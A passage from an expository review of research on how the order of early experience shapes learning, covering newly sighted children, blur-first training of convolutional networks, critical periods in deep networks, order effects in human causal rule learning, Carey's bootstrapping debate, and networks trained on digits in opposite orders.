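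Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness*, studied three people soon after treatment for blindness. The three patients broke still pictures into too many pieces, often taking a patch of a single colour or brightness for a separate object. Aligned edges and the junctions where edges meet did little to help them. But when the parts of an object moved together, they saw it as a whole. Motion also helped them build representations that let them recognise objects in still images. After 10 to 18 months of seeing, they could divide still images into objects much better.

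Infants acquire these cues in roughly the same order, but years earlier. This suggests that a learner can miss the usual age for acquiring them and still do so by the usual route. But the study had only three participants and no comparison group deprived of motion, so it cannot show that motion taught them the other cues. *Motion perception*, a review, also notes that there was no firm evidence that the participants had been completely blind from birth. Any who had some early sight might have been recovering an old skill.

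Reich and Amedi (2015), in *'Visual' parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*, trained adults who had been blind from birth to use a device that turns images into sound. After about 70 hours of training, they could divide up scenes and pick out two- and three-dimensional objects. This skill therefore does not seem to depend on early sight, although the adults already knew by touch what objects are like.

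Other abilities also develop quickly. Sinha and colleagues report that newly sighted children at first could not recognise by sight an object they had just felt, but became good at it in as little as a week. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review, reports that people tested at least six months after treatment tend to compare colours and recognise simple flat shapes about as well as other people do. They have more difficulty with faces, which led Sinha's group to an idea about early vision.

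### The case for a poor start

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, summarise the usual timetable. At three months, infants are about 50 times less sensitive to contrast than adults. By four to six months they distinguish hues much as adults do, and between six and twelve months their vision becomes nearly as sharp as an adult's.

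Sinha's group argues that this poor start is useful because it makes the learner rely on the overall arrangement of a face or an object instead of fine detail, and on differences in brightness instead of colour. If these habits last, the learner will later cope better with distant faces and black-and-white photographs. The group calls this the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis. It requires path dependence, because the early features have to survive years of clear, colourful images that would also have supported other features.

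Children treated for cataracts have trouble judging the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth, which people use to tell faces apart. The standard explanation is that they missed a critical period, a time early in life when the brain needs certain input to develop a skill normally. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) propose instead that the children's first images are too sharp. The retina keeps maturing while a child is blind, so vision just after surgery is sharper than a newborn's, and these children never have to learn from faces so blurred that only the arrangement of the features is visible.

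The same idea predicts that children who gain sight late should depend too much on colour. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, tested ten children born blind, months or years after surgery gave them sight. These children recognised far fewer pictures without colour than with it, while sighted children of the same age did equally well either way. The proposed explanation, according to the National Eye Institute's *Study explains why brain can robustly recognize images even without color*, is that newborns must first tell objects apart by brightness and keep this ability when their colour vision develops. MIT News' *Study explains why brain robustly recognizes images even without color* adds that children who see full colour from their first day of sight may come to over-rely on it.

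### Networks that start with blurred or grey images

Controlling what a baby sees for its first six months would be unethical, so the group used convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. Filters in the first layer usually detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these features. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of training images.

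In the 2018 study, networks trained on blurred faces and then clear ones developed first-layer filters for coarser patterns. They also recognised faces across a wider range of blur than networks trained on other schedules. Katzhendler and Weinshall disputed the study in a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019).

Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) provide a better test of order in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*. They trained groups of AlexNet networks for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. One group saw only clear images, and another saw only blurred ones. A third saw blurred images for 50 epochs and then clear ones for 50, and a fourth did the reverse.

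Networks trained on blurred images and then clear ones did best overall across both kinds of image. Networks trained in the reverse order did not have this advantage, though they saw the same pictures in the same amounts, so the difference was due to order alone. It was stable over three random seeds. Going from grey to colour gave a similar but larger benefit.

Networks that started with blurred images kept only part of that early learning, and were still far from recognising blurred images as well as clear ones. Vogelsang and colleagues review earlier work which found that networks forget much of what they learned from blurred objects once they see only clear ones, though they forget less about faces. For recognising objects at every level of blur, mixing blurred and clear images throughout training worked better than showing either kind first.

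Human vision may be closer to the mixed schedule. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) points out that people see blur throughout life, in anything out of focus or at the edge of vision. An adult who recognises a blurred face may therefore be relying on a lifetime of practice. This makes the coarse features that persist in people weaker evidence of lock-in than they would be if blur ended in infancy.

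#### Does it help to become less adaptable?

Brains generally become less changeable with age, which might protect what they learned first. Vogelsang and colleagues tested this in neural networks by varying the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They kept the rate constant for some networks and cut it to a tenth or a hundredth of its value for others after epoch 50, when the images became clear.

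Cutting the learning rate helped the networks retain what they had learned from blurred images, but by at most six percentage points. Changing the time of the cut made no notable difference. In the colour experiment, 86 of the 96 first-layer filters stayed less sensitive to colour when the rate fell than when it didn't. The corresponding count for blur was only 57 of 96. Networks that had never seen degraded images also improved a little with a falling rate, so part of the gain did not come from preserving early learning. The researchers conclude that the images a network starts with matter more than how quickly it stops changing.

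#### Two pathways from one schedule

Signals from the eye travel to the brain along two main pathways. Cells in the magnocellular pathway respond to coarse patterns and fast changes and are mostly insensitive to colour. Most cells in the parvocellular pathway are sensitive to colour, and many to fine detail. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this division could arise because blur and lack of colour occur together in early life.

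One set of networks trained on clear colour images for 200 epochs. Another trained on blurred, grey images for 100 epochs and then on clear colour images for 100. The second set developed many first-layer filters that were both coarse and nearly colour-blind, like magnocellular cells, while the first set had no such group. This held for all five random starting points.

The filters also affected how the networks classified images. The researchers tested the networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually call this a cat. Networks that started with grey blur classified the pictures by shape much more often than the others. Removing fewer than a quarter of their filters, starting with the least sensitive to colour, eliminated this preference. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had much less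 effect.

The comparison networks, though, were never trained on blurred or grey images, so the difference could come from the images themselves rather than when they were shown. A third set of networks, trained on clear images before degraded ones, would help to settle this. The experiment does show that filters from the first half of training can persist through 100 epochs of images that no longer require them, even when the learning rate never falls.

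### When early blur does lasting harm

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, used almost the same manipulation and reached a much more pessimistic result. They asked whether networks have critical periods like those of animals. Kittens that have one eye covered in their early weeks never see properly with that eye, while the same deprivation has little effect on adult cats.

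They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. To imitate cataracts, the researchers shrank the images to 8 pixels wide and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a varying number of epochs, they switched to the original images and trained for 160 more. Every network therefore trained on the clear images for the same number of epochs, and those with a longer blurred phase had extra training beforehand.

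The extra training did harm. The networks largely recovered if the blur ended within the first 40 to 60 epochs, but if it went on for longer, their final error on clear images was up to three times that of a network that had never seen blur.

Another experiment applied 40 epochs of blur at different points in training. Blur that began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, did the most harm. Later blur had little or no effect, even though it left the network less time to recover. This is the stronger evidence that order matters, because only the timing of the blur changed.

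Achille and colleagues then tried other disruptions:

- Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm. Neither did scrambling the category labels. Once the researchers corrected the problem, the networks quickly caught up.
- Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did.

The second result is surprising, since noise contains no information about the photographs and blurred images contain some. The researchers argue that a network trained on blur learns, falsely, that images have no fine structure. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures, so the early layers can learn useful features from them. On this account, early training is hard to undo when it builds the wrong low-level features.

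#### Measuring how settled a network is

To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues used a quantity called Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when one of its weights changes slightly. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog. If a small change to one weight barely alters the network's probabilities, that weight has little Fisher information, and the network could do without it. For a small change δ, the shift in the predictions is proportional to Fδ², where F is the weight's Fisher information.

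Adding up F over all the weights gives a single number for the whole network:

total F = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here x is an image, y is a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The researchers interpret this total as the strength of the network's working connections.

The total rose quickly during training and then fell, while accuracy kept slowly improving. Networks were most sensitive to blur at about the time the total was high. A network trained normally relied mainly on its middle layers. One that saw blurred images until epoch 100 relied on its top layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images became clear. When the blur ended earlier, the network shifted some of the processing back to its middle layers.

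This is a good description of what changes but a weaker explanation of why. The match between Fisher information and sensitivity is a correlation, and the researchers fitted one curve to the other using three adjustable constants. Critical periods also appear in much simpler linear networks, which can be analysed more exactly.

#### Locating the end of the period

Later researchers have mostly asked which other parts of training matter early. *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Golatkar and colleagues (2019) found that methods for preventing overfitting provide most of their benefit early in training. Kleinman and colleagues (2023) found critical periods in a network's ability to combine information from two sources.

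Fukase and colleagues wanted to identify the end of the critical period while training is still running. They treat all of a network's weights as a single vector and measure the angle between its current direction and its starting direction. They plot this angle against the number of epochs, with both axes scaled by their maximum values, and fit a straight line to each five-epoch stretch. They consider the period over when the slope drops to 45 degrees.

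At that point they stop giving the network extra altered copies of its training images, which take a lot of computation to process. This cut training time by up to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the method detects when the extra copies stop helping, and blur may not stop doing harm at the same time. They chose 45 degrees because it worked in their first experiments, without a theoretical reason.

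### Why the same blur looks harmful and helpful

Achille and colleagues found that networks switched to clear images too late still had smooth first-layer filters, with none of the fine patterns that other networks learn. Sinha's group also found coarse filters that survived the switch. Both groups found that early blur had a lasting effect on the first layer, and they differ mainly in whether they count it as damage.

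| Study | Early images | Later images | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues | blurred, for a varying time | clear, 160 epochs | clear images | up to three times the error |
| Vogelsang and colleagues, on plasticity | blurred or grey, 50 epochs | clear or colour, 50 epochs | clear and degraded images | best overall of the two-phase schedules |
| Vogelsang and colleagues, on pathways | blurred and grey, 100 epochs | clear and colour, 100 epochs | shape against texture | more choices by shape |
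| Jinsi and colleagues | grey, with blur fading over 50 epochs | grey and clear | clear images | higher accuracy |

The choice of test explains much of the difference between the two groups' results. A network that ignores fine detail will do badly on small photographs where detail helps, and well on blurred ones. Achille and colleagues measured the harm from ignoring detail, while Sinha's group mostly measured the benefit.

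But the test cannot explain everything, because Jinsi and colleagues also measured accuracy on clear images and found that early blur helped. They trained networks to sort photographs into more than 500 everyday categories such as "dog" and "truck". The blur faded gradually instead of stopping suddenly, so their networks spent much less time with heavily blurred images. The benefit appeared only when all the images were grey. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that blur emphasises overall shape, which members of an everyday category share.

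The studies blurred images by different amounts. An image shrunk to 8 pixels across can show at most four pairs of light and dark stripes. The blur in the 2025 plasticity study was weaker, leaving about half the contrast in a pattern of 11 pairs. Networks in that study could still learn a lot about texture and small parts during the blurred phase, so they had less to unlearn.

The amount of later training differed even more than the epoch counts suggest. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 160 epochs show the network 8 million clear images, counting repeats, while 50 epochs of ImageNet show it more than 50 million. The harm that Achille and colleagues found might have shrunk with a larger and more varied set of clear images. They write that no amount of further training would undo it, but they tested only 160 epochs on one small dataset.

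The learning rate is another possible cause. In the main experiment by Achille and colleagues, it started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch. If the decline continued through the switch, a network that left the blur at epoch 100 met its first clear image with a rate about one-twentieth of the original, and could rebuild its filters only in very small steps. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a constant rate. The critical period became longer but did not disappear. However, their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting value in the main experiment. A constant high rate might have allowed more recovery.

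In the plasticity study, a falling rate of learning preserved early learning, which the researchers counted as a gain. But slowing down protects whatever a network learned first, so it would do harm if those early features were wrong for the task.

### Comparing children who had cataracts with other children

The network experiments show that starting with blurred, colourless images can give a network coarse features that last. It is harder to establish whether the same happens in children, because children who had cataracts differ from other children in much more than the quality of the first images they saw.

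Late-sighted children went without useful sight for months or years, which could itself have prevented some skills from developing, as the critical-period explanation holds. Vogelsang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but argue that missing out on early blur explains several deficits at once. The children also have difficulty with large-scale motion, illusory contours and very small misalignments between lines, all of which require combining information over a wide area. But many skills require this, so a general effect of blindness could produce similar deficits.

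After surgery, these children's colour vision reaches normal levels within days, but their vision remains less sharp than other people's. A child who sees colours well and outlines poorly has a good reason to rely on colour today, regardless of what happened in infancy. Comparing these children with sighted children of the same age does not rule out this explanation. The two groups also differ in how long they have been able to see. A ten-year-old who had surgery at eight has had two years' practice at recognising pictures, compared with ten for a sighted classmate.

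The children's histories vary widely, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and the groups are small. Jinsi and colleagues add that the rest of the brain matures during the years of blindness regardless of what the eyes receive. Late surgery therefore changes the learner's age as well as the order of the images.

Some evidence goes against the hypothesis. The magnocellular pathway handles fast changes, so if it depends on early blur, people who gained sight late should be poor at seeing flicker and other rapid changes. Vogelsang and colleagues report that this ability survives early blindness better than the ability to see fine detail.

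Two individual cases also fit poorly with the idea that blurred early vision helps later recognition. S.R.D. was blind from birth until surgery at 12, so she missed the newborn's blurred phase. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* reports that 20 years later her vision was not sharp, but she did well on a wide range of more complex visual tasks. M.M., the subject of *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade of Recovered Sight*, lost his sight at three and regained it at 46. He had gone through the blurred phase, yet more than ten years after his operation he still had trouble recognising objects and faces. He was also 34 years older at his operation than S.R.D. was at hers, which may matter more than what he saw as a baby.

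## How adults given the same examples in two orders reach different concepts

An experimenter can give a group of adults the same examples and vary only the order, which isn't possible with children who gain sight late. Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022) did this in *Powering up causal generalization*, using a puzzle about "magic eggs".

An egg rolls into a stick made of segments, and the stick changes length. The eggs have different numbers of stripes and spots, and participants have to work out how these affect the stick. The hidden rule is:

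new segments = stripes × segments − spots

For example, an egg with one stripe and one spot shortens a stick of three segments to two. The six trials below follow the rule and illustrate the design. In the simple batch, the eggs have no spots, so the rule only multiplies the number of segments by the number of stripes. In the mixed batch, both stripes and spots affect the result.

| Batch | Stripes | Spots | Segments before | Segments after |
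|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Simple | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One group saw the simple batch first and another saw the mixed batch first. After three trials, participants wrote down their guess at the rule and predicted the result for eight new pairs of egg and stick. Then they saw the other three trials and did both again. The earlier trials stayed on the screen, so both groups had the same evidence when they gave their final answers. Each prediction could be any length from 0 to 16 segments, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. According to the instructions, which the Bramley Lab has put online, the same causal relationship held throughout and participants could repeat each test as often as they liked.

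### What the two groups learned

The 2022 study had 165 participants, including a third group described below. After all six trials, the simple-first group got 46.9% of its predictions right and the mixed-first group got 33.0% right. The groups differed much more in their written answers, where 39.3% of the simple-first group and nobody in the mixed-first group stated the true rule. Knowing part of the rule is enough to get some predictions right, which would explain how the mixed-first group scored well above chance.

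In the simple-first group, 51.8% worked out from the first batch that stripes multiply the segments, and 75.9% of these people later stated the full rule. These percentages imply that everyone in the group who found the full rule had found the multiplication first.

Most of the mixed-first group (81.8%) began with a complicated answer. A typical one was that the stick grows if the egg has more stripes than spots, shrinks if it has fewer, and otherwise stays the same. This rule fits all three mixed trials in the table but fails on the first simple trial, where an egg with one stripe and no spots leaves the stick unchanged.

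Zhao and colleagues later published four experiments with 570 participants, the first of which is the 2022 study. The second repeated it with the roles of stripes and spots swapped. Pooling the two gives these results:

| Measure | Simple batch first | Mixed batch first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a complicated rule after the first batch | 31.7% | 89% |
| Stated the true rule after both batches | 37.8% | 6% |
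| Correct predictions after both batches | 44.7% | 22.6% |

The pooled gap in accuracy is wider than the gap reported for the first study, but the researchers found no sign that the effect of order differed between the two experiments. The mixed-first group also learned less from the simple batch. Right after seeing that batch, 40.2% of the simple-first group wrote that one feature multiplies the segments, compared with 24.8% of the mixed-first group (about 31% counting those who stated the full rule).

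Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues report that in both experiments the mixed-first group spent longer on the task than the simple-first group and rated it harder.

### When the evidence fits two rules

For the third group, the first batch was the simple one, but every egg in the second batch had exactly one stripe. Multiplying by one does nothing, so these trials can't show whether the subtraction comes before or after the multiplication. Two rules fit all six trials equally well:

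- stripes × segments − spots
- stripes × (segments − spots)

The two rules make different predictions about new eggs. If an egg with two stripes and one spot hits a stick of three segments, the first rule predicts five segments and the second predicts four.

Across the first two experiments, 24.5% of this group stated the first rule and only one person stated the second. Perhaps people had found "stripes × segments" in the first batch and then treated it as a single piece. But they may simply have followed the school convention of multiplying before subtracting.

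To tell these explanations apart, the third and fourth experiments compared this schedule with one that swapped its two batches. If people reuse whatever they find first, "segments − spots" should become the single piece in the swapped order, and people should favor the second rule. The share of people who stated the first rule fell from 25.4% to 8.7%, but only five people stated the second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people prefer to add and subtract separate effects, and that some reread the trials in an order that suited this preference.

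So the order affected how many people found a rule much more than it affected which rule they found. This is some evidence for convergence, since a shared bias can lead learners to the same concept even when the order of the evidence favours another.

### A learner that stores what it finds

The researchers' model treats a concept as a small program built from pieces in a library. The library starts with the number of stripes, spots and segments, the numbers 0 to 3, and addition, subtraction and multiplication. When the model finds a program that fits the evidence, it can add the program and its parts to the library and later use each as a single piece.

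To propose a concept, the model either builds a new combination or reuses a stored program. Suppose the library has C entries, counting repeats, of which N are different, and M of the entries are one particular program. Then:

chance of building something new = (α + N × d) / (α + C)

chance of reusing that program = (M − d) / (α + C)

The settings α and d control how readily the model builds new combinations. If α is 1, d is 0.5, and "stripes × segments" accounts for three of seven entries, the chance of reusing it is 2.5/8, or 31%. Storing it once more raises this to 3.5/9, or 39%. Program length doesn't appear in the formula, so a long program becomes as easy to use as a short one stored equally often.

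The model's search for new combinations is very limited. The version that fits people best tries combinations two layers deep about 400 times less often than those one layer deep, and it makes only two rounds of search per batch.

With the simple batch first, this is enough:

1. The model looks for a program that fits the three simple trials. "Stripes × segments" needs only one operation, so the model finds it and stores it.
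2. The model looks for a program that fits all six trials. It subtracts spots from the stored piece, which is again only one operation, and has the true rule.

With the mixed batch first, the search fails twice:

1. No single operation fits the three mixed trials. The true rule needs two operations, one inside the other, so the model usually finds nothing and stores nothing useful.
2. The simple trials arrive, and the model looks for a program that fits all six. "Stripes × segments" fits the new trials but not the mixed ones, so the model rejects it. The true rule is still two operations away.

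By the second step, the model has the evidence for the useful piece, but it never processes the simple trials on their own, so its predictions do not improve between the two batches. People's predictions improved a little. Because participants could scroll back, the researchers added a version of the model that reprocesses the evidence. This version blends the predictions of a learner who takes the batches in the given order with those of a learner who takes them in reverse, and it reproduces the small improvement.

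About half of the people who began with a complicated rule kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simple batch. Neither version of the model can fail in this way, because its vocabulary has no "if" and so cannot express rules like "if there are more stripes than spots, the stick grows". The model explains why a learner might lack a useful piece of a concept, but it doesn't explain why people keep a bad rule.

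### How the models compare

The main alternative is a Bayesian model that generates 100,000 candidate programs from much the same basic pieces, discards any that get a trial wrong, and weights the rest by their prior probability. Its vocabulary is fixed, so it never stores a combination of pieces for reuse.

The table compares models by log-likelihood, which measures how much probability each model gave to the answers people chose. Each number is the improvement over random guessing, calculated from the scores Zhao and colleagues report. The last row is a regression model that fits smooth curves to the trials and has no explicit rules.

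| Model | Simple first | Mixed first | One-stripe batch second | One-stripe batch first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores programs and reprocesses evidence | 1,233 | 1,092 | 2,486 | 1,828 |
| Stores programs, never goes back | 1,191 | 979 | 2,067 | 1,595 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 895 | 228 | 1,790 | 1,546 |
| Smooth regression | 80 | 464 | 587 | 1,034 |

The fixed-vocabulary model does worst on the mixed-first group, where even the regression model does better. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, in *Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse*, explain that the fixed-vocabulary model has probably found the true rule by the time it has seen all six trials, whatever their order. It therefore predicts almost no order effect, and predicts that the mixed-first group will do far better than that group did.

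This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage, because the fixed-vocabulary model also searches far more than the others. The 2022 study has a fairer comparison, with two models that store nothing and search only one or two layers deep. The one-layer model can't reach the full rule in either order, while the two-layer model can reach it in both and is therefore more accurate than people on the mixed-first order. The storage model fitted best, but it beat the two-layer model by only 117 points, compared with the two-layer model's lead of 1,034 over random guessing. Most of the improvement over random guessing therefore comes from treating concepts as programs. Neither comparison includes a learner that simply sticks with its first guess, which would also show an order effect.

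*Bootstrapping in Geometric Puzzle Solving*, by He, Zhao and Bramley, provides more direct evidence that people reuse what they have found. In the experiment, 162 people built shapes from L-shaped pieces. One group practised on puzzles whose solutions involved adding a piece and then rotating everything, and the other on similarly difficult puzzles that involved flipping. The first group then did better on all four of the harder test puzzles, including one that needed both rotating and flipping, which 37% of the first group solved, against 18% of the second. The two groups practised on different puzzles, so this is evidence of reuse but not of an order effect.

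### Why order makes no difference to an ideal learner

An ideal Bayesian learner is indifferent to order because it multiplies its scores for every possible rule:

P(rule | trials) ∝ P(rule) × P(trial 1 | rule) × … × P(trial 6 | rule)

In the egg task, each factor after the first is 1 if the rule fits the trial and 0 if it does not. Each trial therefore eliminates the rules that do not fit it, and the same rules remain whatever the order of the trials.

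This holds when the data are exchangeable, meaning that the same observations are equally probable in any order. They are not exchangeable if the order gives information, for instance because the rule might change halfway through, as the language did in the experiments with two artificial languages. The instructions here ruled out such a change. A participant could still have assumed that the experimenter had put the trials in a helpful order, but that would have been a poor guess for the mixed-first group.

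The formula for reuse depends only on how often the model has stored each program, not on when. Similarly, only the set of draws matters for the urn of coloured balls in Page's essay. Order still affects the model because its search is limited, so the order of the examples determines which programs it finds in time to store. If it searched thoroughly, it would find the true rule from the mixed batch alone. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that two learners with the same abilities and initial beliefs can therefore interpret the same evidence differently.

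The effect also appears with numbers. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a task in which people see examples from a hidden category of numbers. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 in that order tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes second to last, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. A model that updates its guesses after each number reproduces this difference. It also fits people's answers better than an earlier model built for the task, and uses less computation.

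### Would the difference last?

In the toy model with two weights, a learner could get stuck because the later evidence fitted more than one answer. The mixed-first group got stuck even though the simple trials contradicted many of their rules. They had not forgotten the evidence, since all six trials were still on the screen. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley conclude in *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search* that unsuitable early concepts are hard to give up.

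That may be so, but the experiments tested it only briefly. A session took about ten minutes, and participants gave their final answers straight after the sixth trial. The researchers did not give the mixed-first group more trials, another attempt the next day, or a hint to start with the eggs that had no spots. In the reprocessing model, a learner who takes the simple trials first usually finds the rule, so such a hint would probably help a lot. Until someone tries these changes, the experiments show a large order effect but provide only weak evidence of lock-in.

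School mathematics may show a longer-lasting effect of order. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey argues that early arithmetic strengthens the idea that numbers are just the counting numbers, because it teaches multiplication as repeated addition. Children then interpret fractions in terms of counting numbers, and some deny that there is any number between 0 and 1. Carey reports that half of college-bound students who take the SAT, an American admissions test, don't understand fractions and decimals. But nearly all these students learned counting first, so there is no comparison group, and fractions might be just as hard in any order.

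### Carey's bootstrapping and its critics

In Carey's stronger version of bootstrapping, memorising the count list helps children think of exact numbers they could not represent before. At first "one, two, three" means no more to a child than "a, b, c", and Carey calls the list a placeholder structure. Separately, the child learns the first few number words by storing small sets in memory, so that "two" applies to any group that pairs off exactly with a stored set of two. The child then notices that the same words begin the count list and that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object, and infers that every word in the list means one more than the word before.

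As in the egg task, learners need the component concepts before they can use the evidence. A child who knows only "one" and "two" takes "seven" to mean roughly "some", and cannot say how many objects there are when one is added to a group of seven.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept that is new in Carey's sense. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

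1. To learn a concept is to confirm a hypothesis about what it means.
2. To confirm a hypothesis, a learner must first be able to represent it.
3. If the learner's existing concepts cannot define the new one, the learner cannot represent the hypothesis.
4. So the learner cannot learn the concept.

Georges Rey makes a similar objection to learning by analogy. To see that the count list and the growing sets are alike, a child must already represent what they have in common, which is that each step adds one. But that is what the child is supposed to be learning. If Rey is right, Carey's account is circular.

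One reply is that people can learn how symbols relate to one another before they know what each one means. The philosopher Ned Block recalled learning terms like "mass" and "acceleration" this way in his first physics course. A student who knows only that force equals mass times acceleration can work out that, for a given force, more mass means less acceleration. The student can then look for concepts related in this way, or adjust existing ones until they are.

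Clatterbuck and Gentry think this shows how language can guide learning, but not how a radically new concept arises. They propose that learning can change which features a person uses to judge similarity. Things that used to seem unrelated may then form a group, which the learner did not need to describe in advance. They thus answer Fodor by denying that all learning is hypothesis testing.

The egg model doesn't need such an answer, because its starting vocabulary can define every concept it learns. Two such learners with the same vocabulary could in principle reach the same concepts, and order affects only which ones they find before they stop searching. If Carey is right, learners may also differ in which hypotheses they can consider. More evidence would then not be enough to lead them to the same concepts until the learner who lacked a concept had built it.

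## Networks taught in opposite orders and then trained identically

The obvious way to test whether order matters to a neural network is to teach one network task A and then task B, and another B and then A. But a network usually forgets some of the first task while learning the second. The two networks will therefore differ, but perhaps only because they have forgotten different things, and a little more training on both tasks might make them alike again.

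A shared final phase helps separate forgetting from more lasting effects of training order. After learning tasks A and B in opposite orders, both networks train on the same mixed examples of A and B in the same sequence, so each can relearn what it lost. In the earlier two-weight model, mixed training brought both learners to the same answer. If two larger networks still differ after a long final phase, forgetting is a much less likely explanation.

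### Handwritten digits in two orders

Mutlu used this design in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The two convolutional networks in each pair started with identical weights. One trained for ten epochs on the digits 0 to 4 and then for ten on 5 to 9, while the other did the reverse. Both then trained on the same 50,000 images, 5,000 of each digit.

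In the final phase, both networks trained on the same batches of 128 images in the same order, with one weight update per batch. This phase had 10,000 updates in the main experiment, about 26 passes through the images and roughly twice as much training as the two earlier phases combined. Mutlu cleared the networks' momentum before this phase, so any lasting effect of the earlier order had to be in the weights.

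To compare the networks, Mutlu gave both of them the same 2,000 test images and calculated CKA at two layers, the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. The history score is:

history score = 1 − (CKA at the convolutional layer + CKA at the fully connected layer) / 2

A score of 0 means that the networks do not differ as measured by CKA. If the two CKA values were 0.90 and 0.82, for example, the score would be 0.14.

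A pair counted as matched in behaviour if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard during the 10,000 updates. When they first met it, their average history score was 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3.1% of images.

| Experiment | Pairs | Updates in the final phase | History score | Images with different answers |
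|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, when first matched | 16 | up to 10,000 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| Main experiment, all pairs at the end | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Longer final phase | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when first matched | 5 | up to 10,000 | 0.162 | 3.2% |
| Lower learning rate, ReLU | 5 | 50,000 | 0.155 | 2.6% |
| Lower learning rate, LeakyReLU | 5 | 50,000 | 0.115 | 1.4% |

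The disagreement is large for networks this accurate. At the end of the main experiment, each network got about 1.5% of the test images wrong, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7% of images. Two such networks with no mistakes in common would disagree on about 2.9%. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the networks in a pair made almost entirely different mistakes.

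Five times as much shared training did not bring the networks closer together. The history score rose in four of the five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, although Mutlu considers five pairs too few to show that the score generally rises with longer training.

But the networks may have had less chance to converge than the number of updates suggests. Every pass used the same 50,000 images, so a network that already classified them all confidently had almost no error left to learn from. Learning can then stop at different solutions, as in the two-weight model. Representations can also settle well before performance does. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks on geometric questions about cities and found that their representations were nearly fixed after about 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising.

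### What differed between the networks

A low CKA value might mean that one network had lost information about the digits that the other kept. To check this, Mutlu froze all 40 networks from the main experiment and trained a new simple classifier on the output of each network's fully connected layer. With 25 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers did about 1.0 percentage point better on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. The advantage fell to 0.6 points with 50 examples, 0.3 with 100 and 0.1 with 500. So the two groups of networks contained nearly the same information about the digits, but it may have been slightly easier to extract from those that had learned 0 to 4 first.

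Another experiment tested whether the results depended on learning separate sets of digits. Both early tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, and the final phase mixed the two. All five pairs of networks matched in behaviour, and their history scores were as high as before.

The last experiment replaced ReLU, the function that the original networks applied to each unit's output, with LeakyReLU. ReLU turns every negative value into zero. If a unit's value is negative for every image, the unit always outputs zero and gradient descent no longer changes its weights, so it can stay stuck in a state it reached early in training. LeakyReLU instead multiplies negative values by a small number, 0.01 in this experiment, so the unit can still learn.

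After 10,000 updates the two activation functions gave almost the same history score, but after 50,000 the LeakyReLU score was about a quarter lower on average, and it was lower in all five pairs. This fits the idea that some of the difference persists because parts of the network can no longer change, which is called loss of plasticity. But five pairs are too few to be confident. Even when all five differ in the same direction, one of the two tests Mutlu used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Most of the difference also remained with LeakyReLU, so stuck units can't be the whole explanation.

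### A missing comparison

The history score could be well above zero even if the order of the digits made no difference, because small random differences early in training can lead two networks to different solutions, as Kwok and colleagues found. To measure this effect, Mutlu would have needed pairs with the same history that differed only in random seed or batch order, and the paper reports none. If such pairs also scored about 0.14, the experiment would show only that training can produce different solutions, whereas a score of 0.03 would mean that most of the difference was due to the order of the digits.

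Other researchers have used this kind of baseline for years. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) judges similarity scores against the distance between networks that differ only in their random seed. That distance can be large. Park found that CKA varied substantially between seeds even when the networks had learned the same task.

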